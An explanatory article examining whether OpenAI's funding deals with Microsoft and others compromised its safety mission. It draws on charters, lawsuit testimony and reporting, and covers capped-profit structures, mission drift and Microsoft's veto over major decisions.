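# Faustian bargains at AI labs: how staff and critics weigh corporate funding against the safety mission

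## What is the bargain between an AI lab and a corporate funder?

A mission-driven AI lab is a research organization that builds advanced AI and promises to put a public purpose, its mission, ahead of profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is the best-known example. Others are Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, and Google DeepMind, which began as an independent London company and has belonged to Google since 2014. All three have relied on billions of dollars from large technology companies. Microsoft was OpenAI's main corporate backer for years, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google funds DeepMind.

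A corporate funder gives an AI lab cash and compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. It often provides the compute as credit on its own cloud service. In return, the lab gives the funder some mix of a share in future profits, the right to use its technology, and a commitment to buy more compute from it. Critics argue that, beyond the terms of the contract, the lab gives up its freedom to follow its mission when doing so is expensive.

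### OpenAI before the investors

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and may earn money but not distribute profits. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its goal as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders reasoned that human-level AI might do enormous good or enormous damage, and that nobody could tell when it would arrive. They wanted a leading lab to exist by then that would "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Donors including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was also a donor, so a big technology company supported OpenAI from the start without becoming a shareholder.

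OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit partly in response to Google. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's protest against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes an email from the founding period. The email's writer thought humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, preferred that someone other than Google do it first, and proposed a nonprofit so that "the tech belongs to the world".

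In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI stated that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though its later contracts define the term differently. OpenAI declared a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, using the legal term for a duty to put someone else's interests before one's own. It expected to need "substantial resources", and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Under the merge-and-assist clause, OpenAI also promised that if a safety-minded rival with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

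The charter also explains why OpenAI could not keep running on little money. It says that advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough, and that OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence over how AGI turned out. A lab that accepts this premise has to roughly keep up with its richest competitor, so the tension with funders was part of the mission before any investor had signed an agreement.

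Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated OpenAI's mission but not its earlier promise to help a rival. He wrote that he expects OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the two documents and drew attention to the omission. Altman's version is much weaker because it doesn't specify when OpenAI must act, and OpenAI could honor it without ever yielding to anyone.

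### What frontier AI costs

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes thousands of specialized chips processing enormous quantities of data for weeks or months. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it wanted investors because it had decided to scale up much faster than planned, which would take billions of dollars. It said the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power as well as better algorithms.

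The nonprofit had far less money. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, while DeepMind's total expenses that year were $442 million. In *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, Kahn (2019) reported that computing for a single project, a team of AI systems that played the video game Dota 2, was estimated to cost millions of dollars. The research director, Ilya Sutskever, earned more than $1.9 million in 2016. Kahn also noted that many rival labs were part of companies with huge cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time, a disadvantage for the nonprofit that better fundraising would not have removed.

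By 2021, OpenAI had received only $133 million of its pledged donations, according to its tax filings. In a post about its dispute with Musk, OpenAI wrote that he withheld funding in late 2017 while bargaining for majority equity, initial control of the board and the post of CEO, and that Reid Hoffman, another donor, covered salaries in the meantime. According to a timeline OpenAI published in response to Musk's lawsuit, he advised it in December 2018, after leaving the board, to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". This account serves OpenAI's interests, but if it is right, donors, like corporate funders, can use money as leverage, and a lab that relies on gifts is still exposed to that pressure.

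DeepMind instead secured funding by selling itself to Google. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), the sale gave it "a parent company that prints cash", which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. Those two labs now need far more money than philanthropy provides. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, which shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That revenue is thirty-three times what OpenAI's donors pledged in 2015. People still argue about whether OpenAI could have found other money in 2019, when the sums were smaller.

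### What "Faustian bargain" means

In the German legend, the scholar Faust signs a contract with the devil, who gives him knowledge and pleasure for a term of years and then takes his soul. Someone who calls a lab's funding deal Faustian charges that the lab benefits now but will suffer harm later that is hard to undo. A mortgage also brings a benefit now and an obligation later, but in a Faustian deal the lab cannot buy its way out, the funder decides when to collect, and the lab risks losing the purpose for which it wanted the money.

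Writers use the phrase "Faustian bargain" loosely. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* is a Scientific American opinion article about November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive and took him back within days. It criticizes many tech companies for being "heavily reliant on unreliable Faustian bargaining with venture capital", but this refers to unprofitable technology companies in general. The article describes Microsoft's hold on OpenAI as a leash.

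The journalist Parmy Olson describes a Faustian bargain without using the term. On the podcast Keen On America, she argued that the economics of building AGI forced Altman and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, to align themselves with larger tech companies, and that their humanitarian goals "ultimately faded into the background". She doubts that either man intended this, unlike Faust, who knows what he is signing. If Olson is right, there was probably no meeting at which someone decided to trade the mission for funding.

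### Legal forms that protect a mission

Labs have tried to guard against this outcome through their legal structure. The directors of a nonprofit owe their duties to its charitable purpose. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a company under its nonprofit that could take investment.

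Under nonprofit control, the nonprofit's board governs such a company and can overrule its investors. OpenAI's 2019 rules allowed only a minority of the board to hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI printed this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork.

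OpenAI called the company "capped-profit", meaning that each investor's return stopped at a fixed multiple of the stake and the nonprofit owned everything above it. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors. Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, so if the stake earned $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) quotes a press objection that a cap so high "might as well not exist". OpenAI answered that AGI would be worth orders of magnitude more than the company owed to investors and staff. Both points can be true, because the cap protected the public only if OpenAI succeeded on a scale that no company had ever reached.

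A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit, and the interests of the people the company affects, alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025. The directors do not have to put the mission first. Delaware courts defer to them on how they strike the balance, and members of the public have no right to sue. According to the Harvard chapter, the form therefore protects directors who choose the mission but has few consequences for those who abandon it. Lévesque, a law professor, compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI in its successive forms and with Anthropic, which adds a special trust to its PBC. She concludes that all of them resolve tensions in favor of financial interest. If she is right, a lab's legal form matters less than its need for money.

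### Mission drift and its five routes

Mission drift occurs when the aims of an organization's funders gradually replace its stated purpose. The idea comes from research on charities and on social enterprises, which pursue a social purpose by selling things. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* attributes drift to high dependence on one provider of resources and to conflicting demands from the different fields in which these organizations work, such as charity and commerce. Drift can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, apply the idea to AI companies, where new investors who care more about profit could gradually draw attention away from safety and ethics. They present this as a risk to plan for and do not claim to have measured it.

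According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI changed its mission statement six times over nine years of tax filings, and the 2025 form no longer mentions safety. These changes suggest that the mission may have drifted, but they don't establish that OpenAI's conduct changed, and the sequence alone doesn't show that funders had anything to do with it. An older objection is that OpenAI had no real mission for Microsoft's money to corrupt. Ben Recht, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn in 2019 that anyone who thought Musk and Altman were "forming something for the good of mankind" had been fooling themselves.

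Suppose Lantern, an invented lab with a mission to make AI safe, takes $2 billion from Summit, an invented cloud company. There are five ways the money could influence Lantern's decisions and cause it to drift from its mission.

- Control rights: a contract can give the funder power to decide, to block or to demand consultation, even without a seat on the board. Lantern wants to merge with a more careful rival, and Summit, which has a veto over mergers, refuses.
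- Dependence on one supplier of compute: a lab that can train its models only on the funder's machines cannot afford a serious quarrel with the funder. Lantern would like to hold back a model that Summit is counting on for its office software, but its lease on Summit's chips runs out in March.
- Revenue targets tied to the next payment: a lab that receives its money in installments, each conditional on sales, will favor whatever sells before the deadline. Lantern's safety team asks for six more weeks of testing, and the launch goes ahead in June anyway because $500 million depends on second-quarter revenue.
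- Hiring and promotion: a lab that lives by its products recruits and rewards people who are good at products, and in time those people run it. Three years after the deal Lantern has forty safety researchers and six hundred salespeople, and its new head of research has never worked on safety.
- Faster competition: money lets one lab speed up, its rivals speed up in response, and all of them have less time for caution. Lantern's launch alarms a competitor, which releases its own model two months early with half the tests undone.

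Control rights are easy to overrate because only they show up clearly in a contract. An article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University, for instance, concludes that Microsoft lacked the power to help steer the venture because it had no seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board. That doesn't follow if the funder has a veto, and it overlooks compute. Altman once told an interviewer, as quoted in the Harvard chapter, that OpenAI's work "would be effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees the same dependence across the field, because developers need more and more compute and a few companies own most of it.

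The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic shielded their boards from ordinary shareholders but then gave equity to staff and suppliers, who want profit just as much and can also halt the work by leaving. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". It concedes that applying the idea to OpenAI's 2023 crisis is speculation.

OpenAI anticipated some of these problems. In its charter, it warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". In a July 2019 post quoted by Willison (2026), it said it would license some of its technology through Microsoft rather than build a product, the obvious way to cover its costs, because building one "would mean changing our focus". Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that OpenAI was never obliged to license its technology and would refuse any license that conflicted with its mission. That answers the worry about control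 rights, at least for licensing. It is less reassuring about dependence, because the right to refuse is of little use to a lab that has no other way to pay for its compute.

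## Did OpenAI need corporate money, and what else could it have done?

Since 2019, Altman and his co-founders have argued that the mission cost more than anyone would donate, so OpenAI had to take investment or leave AGI to Google. Much of the evidence for and against this claim came out through a lawsuit Musk filed in 2024, which accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity into a business, with Microsoft's help, to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The lawyers on each side chose which emails and notes to present, so the record is detailed but partial.

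### The case for taking the money

In a post arguing for a new corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) recalled that in 2015 its founders did not expect to need supercomputers and thought progress depended mostly on the ideas of top researchers. In 2017 OpenAI's software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman testified to a jury that this convinced the founders that they could improve AI quickly only with far more computing power. By 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI.

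When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019, it planned to spend the money on cloud computing, AI supercomputers and talented people. OpenAI had around 100 employees, and richer companies could hire them away by offering them shares. Musk himself helped recruit the OpenAI scientist Andrej Karpathy to Tesla, as OpenAI's lawyer pointed out during testimony reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The new company could give staff what the announcement called "startup-like equity".

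In October 2019, three months after the Microsoft deal, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". Vanian (2019), in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, compared this with United Way, a charity that says it raises $4.6 billion a year. By OpenAI's own $10 billion estimate, Altman was exaggerating, since United Way raises that much in a little over two years. His claim looks more accurate in hindsight. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company's total OpenAI-related spending, including data centers and hosting, would come to "upwards of $100 billion" by that June.

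OpenAI also had to keep up with Google. Its founders had set it up so that someone other than Google might reach AGI first, and a lab that fell far behind could not do that. According to OpenAI's published timeline, Musk said in January 2018 that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure unless it merged with Tesla. Musk and OpenAI, the two sides of the later lawsuit, therefore agreed at the time that a small independent lab would lose.

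The rest of the case concerns influence. OpenAI's charter says a lab must be at the cutting edge to affect how AGI turns out. A careful lab can test safety methods on the most capable models only if it has such models, and its rivals have more reason to copy its precautions if it is ahead of them. If someone will build AGI whether or not OpenAI takes part, refusing the money keeps OpenAI independent but leaves the important decisions to Google. OpenAI made a version of this claim in its 2024 post, where it credited its own progress with encouraging competition and "vigorous innovation on safety" at other organizations.

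Altman repeated the financial part under oath in May 2026. According to the summary of his testimony in Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he argued that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. He was defending the structure, which is a separate matter from whether OpenAI also had to accept Microsoft's particular terms.

### What the donors gave

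The $1 billion in funding that OpenAI announced was partly for show. According to OpenAI's account in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI claims Elon Musk tried to merge it with Tesla*, it had planned to announce $100 million, but Musk urged a bigger number to "avoid sounding hopeless". Donors gave less than a seventh of the $1 billion. The total was $133 million according to the tax filings that OpenAI (2025) cited in a court brief, or $137 million in cash according to OpenAI's 2024 post.

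The best figure for Musk's share of this money is about $38 million. A federal judge treated that total as undisputed in January 2026, after both sides had exchanged evidence, and Musk gave the same total on the witness stand. It includes payments of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in office rent through September 2020, according to the judge's ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Earlier figures differed. Musk claimed $100 million in a 2023 post on X, and OpenAI (2024) put his gifts at "less than $45M". The same judge's ruling of March 2025 referred to more than $44 million, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

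Musk stopped his quarterly payments to OpenAI in 2017, during a fight over control, but kept paying its rent. Altman testified that this left "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in donations in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a live blog of the trial. The major donors included foundations linked to Reid Hoffman and to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the video-game executive Gabe Newell, and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

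Donations fell short, but the founders had lost enthusiasm for them before the 2018 campaign failed. In November 2017 Brockman and Sutskever presented Musk with ways to raise more charitable money, but that same month Brockman wrote in his private notes that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose, and that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. Two months earlier he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In *The truth Elon left out*, OpenAI replied that Musk had cherry-picked these entries and that the surrounding context gives them a very different meaning. A founder who wants to be rich can still be right about the price of computers, so the notes don't refute the need for money, but they make it hard to accept that necessity was the only motive.

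At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo challenged the claim that philanthropy could never have been enough. "You know that Stanford raised $3 billion, right?" he asked. Altman pointed to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the business and replied, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit." But the stake was worth $200 billion in 2026, after the company had succeeded. In 2019, OpenAI needed a first billion and perhaps $10 billion over time. Molo's comparison is also weak, because Stanford can ask generations of wealthy alumni for money, while OpenAI had just missed a target of $100 million. Donors were very unlikely to replace Microsoft's first investment, since that would have taken about twenty times what they gave in 2018.

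### Cheap computing from the cloud companies

OpenAI also got computing at a steep discount, which worked well for a while. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 describes a deal in which Amazon provided $50 million of computing for $10 million. Altman then told Musk by email that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, and complained that Amazon had been difficult about terms, "especially on marketing commits". GeekWire found both documents among more than 200 it reviewed from the lawsuit.

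Microsoft wanted publicity in return. The court order describes the arrangement as discounted computing in exchange for naming Microsoft as a sponsor, and the slide deck mentions a "halo effect" for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This was a mild bargain by later standards. OpenAI lent Microsoft its reputation and could leave for a better offer, which it did. In about two years it moved its main computing work from Amazon to Microsoft and then, for Dota 2, to Google. By OpenAI's count, the credits and discounts came to $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. (The Amazon figure is far below the value Microsoft's slide deck gives for that deal, so OpenAI may have used little of it before switching.) The credits and discounts together were worth roughly three-quarters as much as all the cash donations.

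Microsoft became less generous when OpenAI asked for frontier-scale computing. In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips for the Dota 2 project. Altman followed up in August, promising "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the publicity would help Azure but told Nadella that the cost ruled out the deal. "I won't take a complete bath to do it," he wrote. OpenAI then took the project to Google, although its founders had meant to counter that company.

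A research lab could have run on discounts like these for years by making suppliers compete for its business, but not if it wanted the largest training runs in the world. No supplier would lose that much money for good publicity. The freedom to switch suppliers still had some value, and OpenAI gave it up in 2019 when it made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider.

### A for-profit company under Musk

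OpenAI had one serious offer of money before Microsoft's, from Musk. In the summer and fall of 2017, the four founders discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the right to name four directors on a board of twelve, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk told the jury he expected his majority to shrink quickly as other investors joined.

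Altman did not believe Musk. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's account that Musk was unwilling to sign a contract making his control temporary. When the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk replied, by Altman's account, that perhaps it should pass to his children. Musk also proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that absorption by a car company would not have fit the mission. The talks collapsed, and Musk left the board in February 2018.

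The refusal matters to the argument that OpenAI needed corporate money. OpenAI was short of cash, and its richest backer was, in Altman's words, "proposing to put in a lot of money". The other founders still said no because they thought the terms were wrong, so they evidently believed that some conditions were worse than being short of money. Their motives were mixed again. Brockman wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics", and Altman told the jury that Musk's proposed split of the shares undervalued his co-founders' work. But they did understand that a funder with control could defeat the mission. Less than two years later, they gave Microsoft some control in exchange for money, in the form of an effective veto over mergers and changes of structure, though this was much less than Musk had asked for.

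Musk's company would not have solved the problem either. He testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applies to his own AI company, xAI.

### Asking governments

Public money would have been an obvious source for a project meant to benefit everyone. Most of what is known about OpenAI's attempts to get it comes from an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. According to excerpts quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman warned US intelligence officials in the summer of 2017 about a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could keep up only if the government gave it billions. When they asked for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim in later meetings and promised to send one official proof, which never came.

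An official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Landymore's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. Altman told The New Yorker that he did not recall describing China's efforts in exactly that way. Neither account mentions any money resulting from the meetings. By this account, Altman asked for money to win a race with China that he could not show existed. He did not ask the government to fund safe AI, so the episode is not evidence that it was unwilling to do so.

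The investigation also describes a stranger idea, which staff called the "countries plan". In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, suggested ways to avoid an AI arms race, including an international body through which countries would cooperate on safety. Brockman reportedly proposed the opposite, that OpenAI could get rival governments, including China's and Russia's, to bid against each other for its technology. Governments would pay mainly out of fear that their rivals had already paid. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the goal as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund OpenAI, because that "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

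Executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor. A junior researcher who heard it at a company meeting remembered thinking it was "completely fucking insane". The executives dropped the idea later that month, after several employees talked about quitting. Hedley said Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the thought that the plan "might cause a war between great powers".

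PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that Brockman has said he was not serious and that OpenAI dismissed the account as "ridiculous". Clark's version deserves some caution because he now works for Anthropic, a direct competitor. Still, Farrow and Marantz cite several people and documents from the time, and staff do not usually talk of resigning over a joke. If their account is broadly right, OpenAI's leaders considered a source of money that would have damaged the mission far more than Microsoft did, and employees ruled it out by threatening to leave. Staff might therefore have had some say over the terms of another funding plan too.

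### Microsoft's doubts, and what changed its mind

Microsoft was slow to want the deal. By January 2018 Brett Tanzer, the executive dealing with OpenAI, had told Altman he was struggling to find anyone inside the company to sponsor a bigger partnership. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used to train AI). Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited the lab and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Scott's main worry about refusing was that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure as it left.

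In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft that he planned a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Scott wrote in reply to Nadella and others, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had paid to gather talent in an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". His reply became one of the most quoted documents in the trial.

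On the stand, Scott played this down. He said he had been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue the plans at all, and that the donor he had in mind was his friend Hoffman, who sits on Microsoft's board. At a dinner later in 2018, Scott learned that Hoffman was investing in the new for-profit company and joining the nonprofit's board. Hoffman's investment answers Scott's question for Hoffman but not for the other donors, and the email is plainly about what donors believed they were paying for. Asked whether Microsoft had checked the deal against nonprofit law, Scott said he didn't know and that others handled the legal work.

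The main change between 2018 and 2019 was in Microsoft's view of Google. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he studied how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted to invest. In a memo that month asking Microsoft's board to approve the $1 billion, Scott warned that the company was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a customer that would push Azure hard enough to show Microsoft what it needed to build. Nadella testified that he and Scott had come to see OpenAI's work on large language models, the technology later used in ChatGPT, as more promising than other approaches.

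Not everyone agreed. Gates wanted Microsoft "to just do our own". Hood noted that the cap on profits, which was supposed to protect the mission, was larger than the value of 90 percent of public companies. She was not sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make its real money from OpenAI's spending on Azure, which the cap did not limit.

These documents weaken the claim that OpenAI was desperate and that only Microsoft could rescue it. By the summer of 2019 Microsoft's leaders believed they needed OpenAI to catch up with Google, which ought to have given Altman some bargaining power. Nadella, however, told the jury that Microsoft took an enormous risk on a lab no one else was willing to fund, and diverted scarce computers from its own AI teams to do it, GeekWire reported. He was partly right, and a company that gives up so much will want protection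 for its money. But OpenAI had already raised more than $100 million from a first group of investors that included Hoffman's charitable foundation and Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm. It is not clear whether anyone else would have offered a billion.

### Did OpenAI need these terms?

The evidence supports Altman's claim that donations and cloud discounts would not have paid for frontier models, so OpenAI had to offer somebody a return if it was going to train them. That doesn't mean it had to offer Microsoft the terms it did.

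Under the 2019 agreement, major decisions needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the capital. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so its approval alone was enough, and it could veto any major decision. All the other investors combined had put in less than $200 million. If OpenAI had raised the same billion in equal shares from five companies, none of them could have blocked a merger alone. It could also have kept the size-based vote for financial matters and let the nonprofit's board decide on mergers with a safer rival. Whether Microsoft would have accepted this is unknown, but Scott's memo suggests that it had strong reasons to keep negotiating.

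Altman's side can reasonably reply that OpenAI may have accepted one large investor because it was in a hurry. Scott testified that OpenAI was trying to raise $500 million in 2018, and it seems to have fallen well short of that before Microsoft arrived. Finding five investors instead of one would have taken time, during which Google would have pulled further ahead and staff might have left. But hurry is a weaker reason than necessity, because it came partly from OpenAI's own decision to scale up faster than it had planned.

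OpenAI's need for money also kept growing. In March 2019 it hoped to leave the question of how to earn a return until after it had created safe AGI. By 2020, according to its own later account, it had to show that its technology could make money before anyone would invest more, so it built a product. Microsoft went on to commit $13 billion, more than the entire 2019 estimate, and in December 2024 OpenAI said it once again needed "more capital than we'd imagined". As long as rivals keep spending, a lab that must keep up with them will always need more investment, and it can use that need to justify whatever terms investors set.

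### Did it have to be at the frontier?

OpenAI could have stayed smaller. There is little sign that its leaders seriously considered this after 2017, although they had roughly $240 million in cash, credits and discounts over the nonprofit's early years, which is a lot for a research institute. A smaller OpenAI could have studied safety on models it could afford, published its results and worked on policy. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, offered one opening when he proposed a collaboration on "extending human intellect with AI" rather than beating humans, but he sensed little interest. Hedley's plan for international cooperation also did not depend on having the largest computer.

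This path had drawbacks. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, Ruwitch (2026) notes that the founders wanted a for-profit company to attract top talent as well as money, and many of their best researchers would probably have left for a lab with bigger computers. Research on small models may also miss dangers that appear only in large ones. And if Google had reached AGI first, the smaller OpenAI could have done little except publish advice.

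But the argument for being at the frontier depends on what the frontier would have looked like without OpenAI. Microsoft invested to catch up with Google, and Scott estimated that building its own program without the deal would have been slow and risky. OpenAI therefore gave Google a strong, well-funded competitor sooner than it would otherwise have had one. People who think the main danger was Google building AGI unopposed can count this as a success for the mission. But OpenAI's charter also warned against a race in which nobody has time for safety, and anyone more worried about that should count the earlier competition as a cost that OpenAI's added influence has to outweigh.

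## What did Microsoft get for its money?

Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. In exchange it got a claim on profits, a license to OpenAI's technology, a large customer for Azure, and a veto over OpenAI's most important corporate decisions. The two companies rewrote the contract in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its legal form, and again in April 2026.

### The first billion

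The companies announced few of the terms in July 2019. According to Fortune (2019), OpenAI would train and run its software on Azure, the two companies would develop supercomputers together, and Microsoft would be OpenAI's preferred partner for turning its inventions into products. The money went to the new for-profit company, OpenAI LP, not to the nonprofit above it.

GeekWire also found in the filings from Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had an option to invest a second billion dollars, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and had a commercial license to its technology. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 also listed Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to its partners, and any merger or dissolution.

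OpenAI had to buy its computing from Microsoft, so some of the investment would come back to Microsoft, as Kahn pointed out at the time. Data Center Dynamics later described the $13 billion as coming mainly in the form of cloud credits. But Microsoft still had to divert scarce computers from its own AI teams to supply OpenAI.

The license looked modest at first because Brockman had said OpenAI could refuse to license anything that conflicted with its mission. But in September 2020, Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had trained on the companies' first joint supercomputer. Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The next month, according to internal notes, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" OpenAI, and Nadella said they needed to give Musk's view some thought. According to the trial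 account in Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft ended up with an exclusive license to use and sell OpenAI's technology, along with its "know-how".

### How 85 percent became a veto

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a kind of company in which a general partner runs the business while limited partners put up money and mostly stay out of management. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners. The nonprofit's board could therefore hire and fire the chief executive without asking Microsoft.

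Major Decisions were the exception, because the limited partners' votes on them were weighted by the money each had paid in, and 85 percent of that money was Microsoft's. Microsoft could therefore have outvoted all the other investors combined on a merger, for example. The other stakes were small. Pignolet reports in The Detroit News that $20 million came from the University of Michigan and $50 million from Khosla Ventures and the Aphorism Foundation.

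Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft owned "a significant but not majority" stake in the company. This may well have been true of its share of the profits, since employees also had a claim on those. But it gave outsiders the wrong idea of Microsoft's power, because the rule for Major Decisions counted only contributed capital. Later investments increased the imbalance. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the capital, GeekWire reported.

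Brockman said Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft later had a non-voting observer on the board and gave up that role in July 2024, when regulators in Europe and the United States were worried about its influence. A seat would probably have been worth less to Microsoft than the veto. OpenAI's board had eight members in March 2019, so the others could easily have outvoted one director. A director would also have owed a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission, while a company that uses a contractual veto can generally consider its own interests.

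The veto conflicted with OpenAI's March 2019 announcement of the capped-profit company, in which OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". Four months later, a merger needed the consent of Microsoft, the investor with the most to lose. This weakened the charter's merge-and-assist clause but did not cancel it. OpenAI could still have stopped training its own models and helped a rival, but it could no longer promise to fully combine the two labs.

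Microsoft says it never used this power. Wetter testified that the company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board and had never rejected a request for approval. Musk's lawyers said the approval rights amounted to control, which is too strong a word for a power that only let Microsoft block proposals. But the lack of rejections isn't very reassuring, because OpenAI's leaders had little reason to propose something they knew Microsoft would refuse. OpenAI badly needed Microsoft's approval only once, for the 2025 recapitalization, and Microsoft benefited from it considerably.

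### The next $12 billion

Altman was an accommodating negotiator. In February 2021, during talks about a second investment, he wrote to Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", the outline of the deal, and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed the deal in March for up to $2 billion. Neither disclosed it until January 2023, so for almost two years outsiders judging the partnership knew of at most a third of the money.

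By then Microsoft's leaders worried about depending on OpenAI. Nadella wrote in an April 2022 email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computer's operating system, and Microsoft ended up with most of the profit.) He told the jury that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", according to GeekWire, and that he therefore wanted access to the intellectual property and to keep building Microsoft's own expertise. This was sensible for a company, but it meant that Microsoft would resist any term that could cut it off from the technology.

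Microsoft's third investment, in January 2023, was $10 billion. Altman had told employees that OpenAI first needed $100 million in revenue to justify it. Microsoft announced only a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment". Nadella testified that he had negotiated the best deal he could because his responsibility was to Microsoft's shareholders. He was right about his responsibility, so only OpenAI's side could be expected to protect the mission in these negotiations.

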